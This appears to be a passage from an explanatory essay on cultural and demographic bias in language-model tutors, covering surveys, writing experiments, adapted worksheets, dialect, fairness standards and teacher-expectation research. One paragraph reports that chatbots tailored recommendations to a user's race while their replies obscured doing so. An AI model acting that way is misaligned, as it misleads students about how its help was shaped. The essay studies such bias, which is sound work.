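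A model's country of origin doesn't predict its default cultural values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put Tao and colleagues' ten questions to 12 models, most of them older or smaller than the current leaders. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were all on the self-expression side, including four from Chinese developers. AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, couldn't be placed because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

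### How much the survey answers depend on the question

People's answers to surveys vary with the wording, and models' answers vary more. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, took 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Khan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to weigh saving lives in one country against another. It showed preferences between countries when it had to choose one, but none when there was a neutral option.

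Nguyen and Ahmad compared this kind of noise with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (SD across repeated runs + SD across 30 wordings) ÷ SD of different models' average answers

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, which is about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study.

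This is a good reason not to rank models by their cultural positions, but it barely weakens the claim that they share a default. The signal in this ratio is how much the models differ from one another. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the signal would be close to zero and the ratio very large, however far that answer was from Jordan's.

The language of the question also matters, though changing it doesn't always help. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model could express different values in Chinese and English. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether such shifts bring a model closer to the people who speak the language. They put 101 survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. The table shows how far, on average,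 the models' answers moved towards the human answers, compared with asking the plain question in English. With the plain English question, the gap between the models' answers and the human answers was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
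| "I am from [country]" | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from [country]" | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

The changes in the first two rows are the closest to what a student does, and they had the least effect. A student who writes to a chatbot in Arabic, or mentions living in Egypt, will still mostly get its default answers. It's debatable whether she should get anything else, since her country is weak evidence of her own opinions.

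No prompt could have closed the gap completely, because each model gave a single answer while people within a country disagree. The gains were largest on religion and small on trust in institutions, which suggests that the models represent each country rather coarsely.

### Writing with a model's suggestions

Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary use. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) give more direct evidence from a writing experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indian and 58 American adults online. Each wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random subset (36 Indians and 29 Americans) saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and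 could accept one by pressing a key.

The researchers measured how similar the essays were in meaning and style. Similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, an effect size of 0.44. Some of this increase came from all the writers converging on GPT-4o's phrases, since essays by people from the same country also became more alike.

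Agarwal and colleagues compared each country's assisted writers with the other country's unassisted ones. The suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing, with an effect size of 0.22, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing, with an effect size of 0.12.

The difference between those two figures is the main statistical evidence for a drift towards American style, but that evidence is fairly weak. GPT-4o supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', so the Indians' style would have shifted more even if GPT-4o's style had been halfway between those of the two groups. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote the essays.

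There is stronger evidence that the suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American leave requests 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% of the time with them. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 55% of the time. These emails didn't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's group. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

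GPT-4o's defaults were Western. The first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most writers ignored these suggestions. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without help chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 who wrote with it. But the assisted essays on Indian subjects tended to be vaguer. One person writing about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi over several days of celebration, while an assisted essay described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

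Both groups wrote faster with suggestions, but the Indian participants gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted and had to edit suggestions in slightly more of the tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether the drift continues after the suggestions stop, or how it would affect children who are still learning to write.

### Maths problems with the names changed

Teachers can also ask a model to replace the default, for example by adapting American maths problems for their own students. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) tested this with 60 problems, seven languages and three models from 2025: Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt told the model to act as a primary school teacher in India, Pakistan or Italy and fit each problem to the students' culture. The researchers traced what happened to 6,489 details, such as names, foods and prices.

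The models nearly always changed currencies and people's names. They kept "third-graders", although schools in Pakistan call that year Class 3. Some Urdu and Sindhi versions turned an Easter egg hunt into one for Eid, which has no such custom. In Bengali problems for students in India, 77 of 101 mentions of money used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. A teacher in a hurry could mistake such a problem for a local one.

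Suchdev and Lovato also measured variety, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of mentions that go to each name, food or other item, and the sum runs over all of them. Eight equally common names have an entropy of 3 bits, and four have 2 bits, so losing one bit is like halving the number of names. Entropy fell for every combination of model and language. People's names lost 2.64 bits on average, which is like having about a sixth as many names. Some other losses are harmless. For example, prices became less varied in Urdu and Sindhi, but a class in Karachi may need only prices in rupees.

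The coders recorded changes without judging whether each would suit a local class, and neither was proficient in Bengali, Italian or Sicilian. The egg hunts and the taka are clear mistakes, but the study can't show how common mistakes are.

Automatic methods tend to make the same kinds of substitution. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025) describes a method for languages with little training text that picks out personal names, organisations and currencies to replace. For *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025), researchers rewrote 1,319 American problems for five other regions without changing the numbers or the logic. According to Suchdev and Lovato, models generally solved the American originals best, so a teacher who adapts a worksheet may get slightly less reliable help from a model in solving it.

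### Standard English as a default

When a student asks a chatbot to improve an essay, the chatbot normally rewrites it in standard academic English, the variety that examiners and most employers expect.

The argument for teaching to that standard is practical. A student who writes "she be working late" in an exam or a job application may lose marks or an interview, however good her ideas are. If her tutor never mentions this, she may find out only after it happens. Students who learn the standard at home would gain an advantage if schools stopped teaching it.

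The argument against correcting a student's African American English is that the penalty for using it comes from other people's prejudice. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) cites research on discrimination at work and school against people whose speech or writing identifies them as Black. Correcting the student doesn't address that prejudice and can teach her that her family's language is a mistake. The correction may also be wrong. In African American English, "she be working late" means that she often works late, so correcting it to "she is working late" changes the meaning.

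A tutor could address much of both arguments by teaching standard English as an additional variety and explaining when readers expect it. People would still disagree about whether a first draft or a lab notebook needs it, and about how much it protects students from discrimination. If an employer also discriminates by name or skin colour, standard grammar will help an applicant less than her teachers hope.

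Written English also has more than one standard. Chatbots tend to default to American spellings, which are a poor guide for a student in Nigeria, where schools teach British ones.

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black American adults which language variety an AI system should use in seven settings. The table shows how many chose each answer for three of those settings, including an avatar on an educational platform.

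| Setting | Always standard English | Let the user choose | Detect and adapt | Always African American English | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational avatar | 40 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Completing emails | 72 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Completing text messages | 22 | 34 | 34 | 7 | 7 |

The most popular single answer was that the avatar should speak only standard English, but 56 of the 104 respondents wanted African American English to be available in some form. Only 12 wanted the avatar to detect a student's dialect and switch to it without being asked. Most respondents had been to college, and none was of school age. The question was about how the avatar should talk, so the answers don't show whether respondents would want a tutor to correct a student's dialect.

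Some people may avoid the option because they expect a bad imitation. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans rate text that three models wrote after seeing a few real examples of the dialect. On average, they found the models' text about as authentic as transcripts of real speakers. But GPT-4o mini may have exaggerated the dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2 for the presence of dialect features, its continuations of interviews scored 1.18 and the real ones 0.18. Raters also found Llama 3's imitations of tweets more mocking than the originals.

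### A lesson on the family in Lagos

Suppose a teacher in Lagos asks a chatbot for a lesson on the family for eight-year-olds. If she doesn't say where she is, she might get a worksheet with a mother, a father, two children and a dog, followed by a family tree with one box for each parent. A boy whose grandmother is raising him would have no box for her, and a girl who lives with two aunts and several cousins would have to leave people out. The worksheet would also fit many children in Chicago badly.

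If she adds "in Nigeria", the model might move the family to a village compound, give the father several wives and finish with drumming and jollof rice. Such families exist, but a child who lives in a city flat with parents who work as a nurse and a bank clerk would be learning a foreigner's idea of Nigeria. This is the same fault as advising a Hispanic student to write about family responsibilities.

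The survey gives some reason to expect that naming the country would help with broad values, such as the importance of religion, but the teacher can't learn much about her class from these results. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, large Muslim and Christian populations and hundreds of languages, and any national average hides these differences. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* used an even broader category, grouping Nigeria with Kenya, Tanzania and Morocco.

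A more useful lesson would get its content from the children. It could open with "Who lives in your home, and who looks after you?" and have each child draw the answer. It could include three or four short stories about different kinds of families, such as one whose mother works abroad and phones on Sundays. The model's response might also include a question about which languages the children speak at home. Yoruba, widely spoken in Lagos, has everyday words for older and younger siblings that don't distinguish brothers from sisters, so a worksheet with separate columns for brothers and sisters would translate badly.

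Even this lesson rests on a cultural assumption that children should talk about their home lives in class. Some parents would object, and a teacher with sixty pupils may just want a good story to read aloud. The model could offer her both this lesson and a story.

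## When treating students differently is fair

Nobody objects when a teacher gives a blind student a braille worksheet, even though this treats the student differently. Less obvious cases need a standard of fairness. At least four are in use for educational software, and a tool that meets one can fail another.

### Four standards

The simplest standard requires the same output when only the student's group changes:

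answer(same work, group A) = answer(same work, group B)

Because a model's output is partly random, a paired audit tests whether two prompts that differ only in the student's group produce each possible answer equally often. It isn't always clear what changing only the group means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* explains that anyone who asks how a person would have fared without some trait must decide which related facts to hold fixed. For example, an auditor who changes the group label on an essay written in African American English must decide whether the dialect is part of the work and stays the same, or part of the student and changes with the label.

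Equal error rates apply to decisions that a tool can get wrong, such as who needs a grammar lesson:

share of students needing the lesson who get it: equal in A and B

share of students not needing it who get it anyway: equal in A and B

Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, use the term separation for equal error rates across groups. Their example is software that predicts which students will drop out of a course. If it wrongly flags a larger share of women who are doing well than of men who are doing well, instructors may start to expect less of those women. If it misses a larger share of struggling women than of struggling men, the extra support goes disproportionately to men.

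A third standard compares the quality of help that students get for the same need:

average quality of help at need level n: equal in A and B, for every n

A tool can fail this standard even if it never misjudges who needs help. Suppose its grammar lesson tells students to read a sentence aloud and check whether it sounds right. That works for many native speakers, but an English learner may not hear the mistake and would do better with a rule and some examples.

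The last standard ignores the tool's answers and looks at what students have learned:

outcome gap afterwards < outcome gap before

Kizilcec and Lee use "equality" to mean that both groups gain the same amount, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, and "equity" to mean that the group that started behind gains more.

### One classroom, three rules

In a hypothetical class of 30 students, ten are English learners. Four of the English learners (40%) and four of the other 20 students (20%) need a grammar lesson, meaning that they can't correct their own mistakes. A feedback tool can't measure this need directly, so it counts the mistakes on a page of each student's writing.

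| Students | 0–2 mistakes | 3–5 mistakes | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners who need the lesson | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| English learners who don't | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Others who need the lesson | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Others who don't | 16 | 0 | 0 |

In this class, English learners make more mistakes they could fix themselves, such as a missing "the" in a hurried draft. The tool gives each student either the grammar lesson or a comment on their argument. The right choice raises a student's test score by 10 points, and the wrong one leaves it unchanged. English learners start 10 points behind on average.

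| Who gets the grammar lesson | English learners who need it and get it | Others who need it and get it | English learners who get it needlessly | Average gain, English learners | Average gain, others | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with 6 or more mistakes | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Anyone with 3 or more | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
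| English learners with 6 or more, others with 3 or more | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

A single threshold gives every student the same help for the same number of mistakes, but neither single threshold produces equal error rates. Separate thresholds do, but then a native speaker who makes four mistakes on a page gets a grammar lesson, while an English learner who makes four gets a comment on the argument. Kizilcec and Lee point out that this conflict is typical, because equalising error rates usually requires a different threshold for each group.

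Only the six-mistake rule narrows the gap, and only because the other students learn less. English learners gain 9 points under both this rule and separate thresholds, but their classmates gain one point less under the six-mistake rule. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, suggest the philosopher John Rawls's "difference principle" as a guide to when groups should be treated differently. Under this principle, inequalities should bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. By that standard, the six-mistake rule is no better than separate thresholds, even though it leaves a smaller gap.

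Equal error rates don't guarantee equally good help either. A lesson that relies on a native speaker's sense of what sounds right might add only 4 points for an English learner. With separate thresholds, the tool would still pick the right students equally often in both groups, but the English learners' average gain would fall from 9 points to 7.2.

More accurate predictions would ease these conflicts without ending them. Many people would also want a prediction to mean the same thing in every group, so that among students with a predicted 30% chance of needing the lesson, 30% really do need it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved that this requirement is compatible with a version of equal error rates in only two cases: when prediction is perfect, or when the groups have equal rates of need. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) restates the proof using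 simple averages. Let p be the share of a group that needs the lesson, y the average prediction for students who need it, and x the average for those who don't. If the predictions are right on average, then:

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

This gives x = 0.67 × (1 − y) for the English learners, with p at 40%, and x = 0.25 × (1 − y) for the others, with p at 20%. The two groups can share the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. So whenever need differs between groups, an imperfect tool is biased by at least one reasonable standard.

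*The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) doubts that any one measure could suit every use, and asks designers to be open about which goal they are pursuing. The purpose of each use can guide that choice. A mark is a claim about a piece of work, so the same work should get the same mark. Tutoring is meant to help the student, so giving help according to need is the better standard there. All four standards can also distract from the more basic question of whether the software is beneficial at all. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) objects that much research on fair educational software assumes that it is, and examines only how to share the benefits.

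### The personalisation argument

A defender of the feedback that models give to labelled students could argue as follows:

1. Good teachers adapt their help to what a student needs.
2. A student's group is evidence of what the student needs.
3. Acting on evidence is fair.
4. So a model can fairly adapt its help to a student's group.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is true in the imaginary classroom, where English learners are twice as likely as their classmates to need the grammar lesson. But if a tool relied on the label alone and gave the lesson to all ten English learners, six of them wouldn't need it, and the four native speakers who do need it would miss out. The tool would choose the right help for 20 of the 30 students, compared with 22 for a tool that never taught grammar to anyone.

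Once the tool has the students' writing, labelling them as English learners or native speakers adds little. Either single threshold gets 26 students right, and separate thresholds for the two groups get 28. Surprisingly, the label helps because the tool then requires more mistakes before teaching grammar to English learners than to native speakers. Of the four English learners who made three to five mistakes, only one needs the lesson, whereas both native speakers in that range do. The models that Tan and colleagues tested shifted the other way, towards grammar for English learners.

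Better evidence can make the label unnecessary. If the tool asked the six students with three to five mistakes to correct one of their own sentences, it would get 29 right without using anyone's first language.

Those numbers are invented, and real labels vary in how much they improve predictions. Kizilcec and Lee describe one study in which demographic details improved predictions of students' course results and another in which they made no difference to predictions of dropout. In a third, on college admissions, including race made the predictions more accurate and raised the share of Black applicants predicted to succeed, so removing a label can hurt the group it describes.

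Language models may also use a label badly. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict how 1,000 people had answered questions about their values. Giving GPT-5.1 a profile of each person, with details such as age, education and occupation, slightly raised the average correlation between its predictions and the people's actual answers, from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of the people, its predictions were closer to the typical answers of their demographic group than their own answers were. The answers of a randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer about 50% of the time.

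This is partly good guessing, since a group's average is your best guess about someone if it's all you know about them. But it is a poor basis for teaching, because a lesson for the average English learner may suit few actual ones. When the researchers replaced the profile with a conversation, the figure for GPT-5.1 fell to 32%, but its predictions also became less accurate than with no information about the person. The conversations weren't a fair test of individual evidence, because another model had written them from the same demographic profiles.

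### Is it fair to act on a true generalisation?

Philosophers disagree about the third premise. A common objection is that judging people by their group fails to treat them as individuals. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, shows that this can't fully explain why such judgments are wrong when they are. A lost child in a supermarket who looks for someone in a uniform judges a stranger by apparent group membership but does nothing wrong. Beeghly cites Richard Arneson and Frederick Schauer, who see nothing wrong in principle with relying on sound statistics about groups.

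Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's version of the objection avoids the problem. As Beeghly presents his account, you treat someone as an individual if you use all the relevant information reasonably available to you, including statistics. Beeghly thinks this still fails as a general theory of stereotyping, because a man raised in an isolated sect might have no access to information that contradicts his contempt for gay people, but he would wrong them anyway.

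The test works well as a minimum requirement for a feedback tool, though. The prompt includes the essay, so a comment that follows the label and neglects the essay fails. A tool can still use labels if it gives them no more weight than they deserve beside the other information it has.

How much weight a label deserves also depends on what a mistake costs. If 40% of a group needs some kind of help, giving it to the whole group does more good than harm on average only when:

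0.4 × benefit to a student who needs it > 0.6 × cost to a student who doesn't

The benefit must be more than one and a half times the loss. A link to a glossary easily meets this test, because a student who doesn't need it can ignore it. A grammar lesson that replaces a comment on the argument fails the test in the imaginary classroom, where the benefit and the loss are both 10 points.

Treating people according to an average can still be unfair to those who don't fit it. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, gives the example of employers who hesitate to promote women because, statistically, more women than men leave promising careers for family reasons. Even if the statistic is right, an ambitious woman who never considered leaving loses out because of what other people do. Similarly, every tool and teacher that an English learner with excellent grammar meets may treat her as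 if her grammar were weak.

### When ignoring a group is unfair

None of this means that a tutor should be blind to who its students are. Accommodations for disability depend on noticing a difference. A deaf student needs captions on a video that the rest of the class can hear, and giving everyone the same uncaptioned video would exclude her. (Many countries also require such accommodations by law.)

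Culturally responsive teaching extends the idea to culture. Its advocates want teachers to build lessons on what students know from home and from their communities, and they argue that supposedly neutral lessons already suit the majority. Surveys cited by Tan and colleagues suggest that teachers want this from AI too. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (2025), experts rated AI-written lesson plans for science, technology, engineering, arts and maths in the Global South. They valued the local analogies and indigenous examples, but found the treatment of historical injustices superficial and some of the translations inaccurate. They rated only the written plans, so the ratings don't show whether students would learn more from them.

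Researchers who test language models for fairness have begun to argue that fairness can require treating groups differently. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They wrote eight new tests, each with 1,000 questions that call for treating groups differently and 1,000 that call for treating them alike. One question describes a shop that bans headwear. Under American law, the shop can forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap but normally has to accommodate a hijab. A school that bans hats has to make much the same decision about a student who wears a hijab.

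They score models on two measures:

difference awareness = correct answers where groups should be treated differently ÷ all such questions

contextual awareness = those correct answers ÷ (those correct answers + answers that single out a group where both should be treated alike)

Both measures are necessary because a model that singled out a group every time could score a perfect 1 for difference awareness, but no more than 0.5 for contextual awareness. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular older tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness, and some then denied facts they had previously answered correctly, such as that women were overrepresented in an occupation.

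These results are good evidence that "treat everyone the same" is too crude an instruction. They don't show that tutors should differentiate more, because none of the eight tests is about tutoring and half of them depend on disputed values. In one, the correct answer is that there should be a greater effort to recruit from groups underrepresented in an occupation, an answer that an opponent of affirmative action would mark wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to pick the tests that match their own values.

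Later work shows how hard it is to teach a model to recognize when group differences matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspected that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether group differences were relevant before answering. This produced the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But on recruitment questions, where differences were relevant half the time, eight of the ten models judged them relevant more than 96% of the time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models judging differences relevant even when they are not.

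A model can also reach the right decision for a bad reason. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to recognise when differences matter. The model became more accurate, but its explanations sometimes became more harmful. Asked whether a Catholic diocese could favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, it correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". Further training on safer explanations removed 73% of such cases. An AI tutor could make a similar mistake by rightly offering an English learner a glossary and then telling her that people from her country find science difficult.

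### Telling adaptation from stereotyping

Whether different treatment is adaptation or stereotyping depends mostly on four things. The difference should be relevant to the task. There should be evidence that it applies to this student, and weaker evidence is acceptable only when a wrong guess would do less harm. The student should have a say, and the help should not make the work less intellectually challenging.

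Students can only have a say if they know that a model has adapted to them. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that popular chatbots changed their recommendations according to a user's race, whether or not the user had revealed it deliberately, and that the chatbots' replies obscured this.

A model can adapt its style to a student while keeping the challenge intact, at least for short factual answers. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a method that first writes an answer without using the person's identity, then adjusts only the style, for example for a high school student or someone with a PhD, and checks that the content is preserved. In two of the question sets, simply telling a model to adapt its style made answer quality depend more on identity. With the check, the reading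 level still changed, but quality varied much less between identities.

**An English learner asks for grammar help.** This case is easy because her request is better evidence of what she needs than any label. A native speaker who made the same request should get the same kind of help. The tutor could still go wrong by treating one request as a permanent preference and never commenting on her arguments again.

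The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "paternalistic discrimination" for giving people a benefit because of a trait and without their consent. In a classroom, consent can't determine whether such help is fair, because teachers rightly correct things that students would prefer to ignore, and those who most need help are sometimes the least likely to ask for it. If a student's draft switches tense eight times, a tutor should tell her. But it is a problem if the tutor corrects her tenses because of how she is labelled, and would have asked a classmate with the same draft about evidence instead. A sensible default is to treat the two students alike, and a tool should depart from it only if it has good reason to think that the same mistakes mean different things from different writers.

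**A dyslexic student is offered shorter texts.** Dyslexia makes it harder to read words accurately and quickly, but it doesn't stop anyone from following an argument. If the class is comparing a mine owner's and a miner's accounts of a strike, a version half as long lets the student do the same thinking, provided it keeps both accounts. Length may not be this student's problem, though, and some dyslexic students would rather listen to the full text, so it is better to offer the shorter version than to substitute it without telling the student. If the lesson is meant to practise reading long texts, shortening them changes what the student learns, which is a decision for the teacher and the student to make together.

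In the study by Tan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 told a student labelled female to add how community service could "specifically benefit girls like us" and "foster empathy towards others". The student needed support for a claim about compulsory community service, and her sex doesn't indicate which support would be strongest, even if women are more empathetic on average. Beeghly uses "women are empathetic" as an example of a generalisation that may well be true on average, partly because girls are raised to value empathy and rewarded for showing it. A tutor that keeps steering girls towards empathy adds to those rewards. If the student had written that visiting a nursing home changed how she saw her grandmother, a question about empathy would be a response to her essay, and a boy who wrote the same sentence should get the same question.

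## Whether biased answers lead to unequal learning

A bias in a model's answers doesn't automatically change what students learn. For it to make learning less equal, five things have to be true:

1. The differences that audits find also occur in current tools as schools and students really use them.
2. They make the help worse for some groups of students.
3. They are large and frequent enough to change how much those students learn.
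4. Teachers and students don't correct them.
5. The resulting gap is wider than it would be under the realistic alternative, which may be an overworked teacher or no tutor at all.

If the first four premises hold, a biased tool teaches some students less than an unbiased version would. But schools can rarely choose between those two versions, so whether bringing in AI made learning less equal depends on the fifth premise.

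### Whether the bias reaches real students

At least one of the audited models has been used in real courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tutor at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 and reported the results in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. The tutor ran on GPT-4o. In the audit by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o's essay feedback changed with a student's race and language status.

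Students rarely asked this tutor for that kind of feedback, though. According to the conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Bias in comments on drafts would therefore have affected less than 1% of requests. Lower accuracy for some dialects or languages would matter much more in a tool like this, since it could affect any explanation.

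The Common Sense Media survey found that many teenagers ask AI for feedback. But a general chatbot may have no information about the student beyond the writing, and names affected feedback less than labels did. The first premise is therefore most plausible for tools that draw on school records and for chatbots that store what students have told them. It isn't possible to tell from the audits how often tools do either.

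### Whether softer criticism is worse help

Less accurate answers clearly help students less. The effect of warm comments with little criticism is harder to judge, because criticism only helps students who act on it. Criticism can improve a student's work, but it can also discourage the student, a problem psychologists call the mentor's dilemma.

Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross published the best-known experiments on the dilemma in 1999. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) summarises them. College students received criticism of an essay from a White critic. Some got the criticism alone, some got praise first, and some also read that the critic had high standards and believed they could meet them. This last version, which the researchers call wise feedback, made Black students less likely to suspect the critic of bias and more motivated,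 but made no difference to White students. Putting praise first worked no better for Black students than criticism alone. In follow-up experiments, neither the high standards nor the reassurance was enough without the other.

Yeager and colleagues then tried wise feedback in schools. In their first experiment, 44 seventh-graders, half of them African American and half White, wrote about a personal hero, according to UT Austin (2013). Their teachers returned the drafts with criticism and a handwritten note. A randomly chosen half of the students got a note explaining that the comments reflected very high expectations, which the student could reach. The others got a note explaining only that the comments were feedback on the paper. Among the African American students, 71% of those who got the first note revised their essays, compared with 17% of those who got the second.

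That difference is very large, but with about 11 African American students in each group, it amounts to roughly six children. A second experiment found that the high-expectations note also improved final drafts. UT Austin describes a follow-up in which discipline incidents fell the next year and college enrolment was higher more than five years later. Such lasting effects from one note are surprising and need a much larger replication.

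These experiments give some reason to think that praise bias does harm. Opening with praise, as models often do, didn't help Black students take criticism. Yeager and colleagues warn that students may even read inflated praise as a sign of low expectations, which would confirm their suspicion that someone is stereotyping them.

The experiments don't show that softer AI feedback teaches students less. In the school experiment, every student got criticism and only the accompanying note changed, so it didn't test the effect of withholding criticism. The note's effect also depended on trust in a particular teacher. A student who doesn't suspect a chatbot of prejudice has no mistrust of that kind to overcome, and one who knows that a chatbot can send the same encouragement to millions of people may not find it very encouraging. A student also can't tell from a single comment that her race affected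 it.

The effects of missing information are more likely to carry over to language models than the psychological effects are. If a comment doesn't mention that the evidence is weak, a student who hasn't noticed the problem won't fix it, regardless of how she feels about the tool.

### How much expectations affect learning

A 1968 experiment by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson provided early evidence that a teacher's false belief about a student can change how much the student learns. They gave an IQ test to children in a mostly poor elementary school, picked a fifth of them at random, and told the teachers that the test had identified these "bloomers" as about to make dramatic progress. Eight months later, the bloomers had gained nearly 4 IQ points more than their classmates, as Raudenbush (1984) recounts in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*. Critics objected that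 the result depended on the youngest children, whose scores were unreliable, and that the teachers gave the second test and could have coached the bloomers.

Raudenbush combined 18 experiments of this kind and found an average effect of 0.11 SD, or less than 2 IQ points, with individual results ranging from −0.13 to 0.55. Whether the tester knew which children had been labelled bloomers made no clear difference, which counts against the coaching explanation. The effect depended strongly on how long teachers had known their pupils before receiving the false information, and was larger when they had known them for less time.

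Teacher expectations may affect schoolwork more than IQ. Raudenbush cites a 1980 review that put the effect on schoolwork at 0.38 SD, and other estimates range from about 0.1 to 0.7. In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) conclude from 35 years of research that the effects are usually small and more likely to fade than to build up, though they may be powerful for students from stigmatised groups. They add that expectations may predict results mainly because teachers are often right.

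More recent studies use teachers' actual expectations. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) uses North Carolina records in which teachers rated each pupil's mastery on a four-level scale. Some teachers consistently rate pupils more generously than others, so Hill and Jones could compare the same child's results under more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised test scores by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The tests were multiple-choice, so generous marking can't explain the gain.

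The gain generally didn't last into later years, except among pupils who had the same teacher two years in a row. For them, the first year's optimism had an even larger effect on scores in the second year.

Teachers' expectations may also affect how much education students complete. In *Teacher Expectations Matter*, Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2018) studied high school students whose two teachers sometimes disagreed about their chances of finishing college. According to a summary by the think tank Brookings, a student whose teacher has 40% higher expectations is 7% more likely to complete a four-year degree. The average difference between teachers' expectations for White and Black students was also 40%.

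Papageorge and colleagues also found that teachers generally overestimated students' chances, and that White teachers did so more for White students than for Black students. If this optimism helps students, accuracy isn't enough to make a tool fair. A model could predict every student's prospects correctly and still leave Black students at a disadvantage if White students kept getting encouraging overestimates from people.

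It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. A model that starts each conversation with only a short profile is in much the same position as a teacher in the first week of term, when false information had the most effect. In the counselling study, a label likewise changed the models' advice most when the prompt contained little else about the student. A student who uses one chatbot throughout school may also resemble, in some ways, the pupils who kept the same teacher.

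A chatbot has fewer ways than a teacher to act on an expectation. Hill and Jones describe research on four ways teachers treat promising pupils differently: a warmer climate, more feedback on their work, more attention and harder material, and more chances to succeed. A chatbot can affect the feedback and the difficulty of the material, but it has little control over the classroom climate.

The human studies also measure something slightly different from bias in a tutor. The classic experiments raised teachers' expectations of randomly chosen children, so they don't show how much low expectations harm learning. Hill and Jones measured the effect of having a generally optimistic teacher, not one who expects less of one pupil than of another.

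### How much biased help students receive

Many students use AI tutors too little for a modest bias to matter. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students could open the tutor with one click during every exercise, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutor, which students were supposed to use for an hour a week but used for an average of about two minutes in one district and five in another.

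A rough formula shows how the size of a bias combines with how often students encounter it:

added gap = loss if all feedback were biased × share of feedback that is biased × share that nobody corrects

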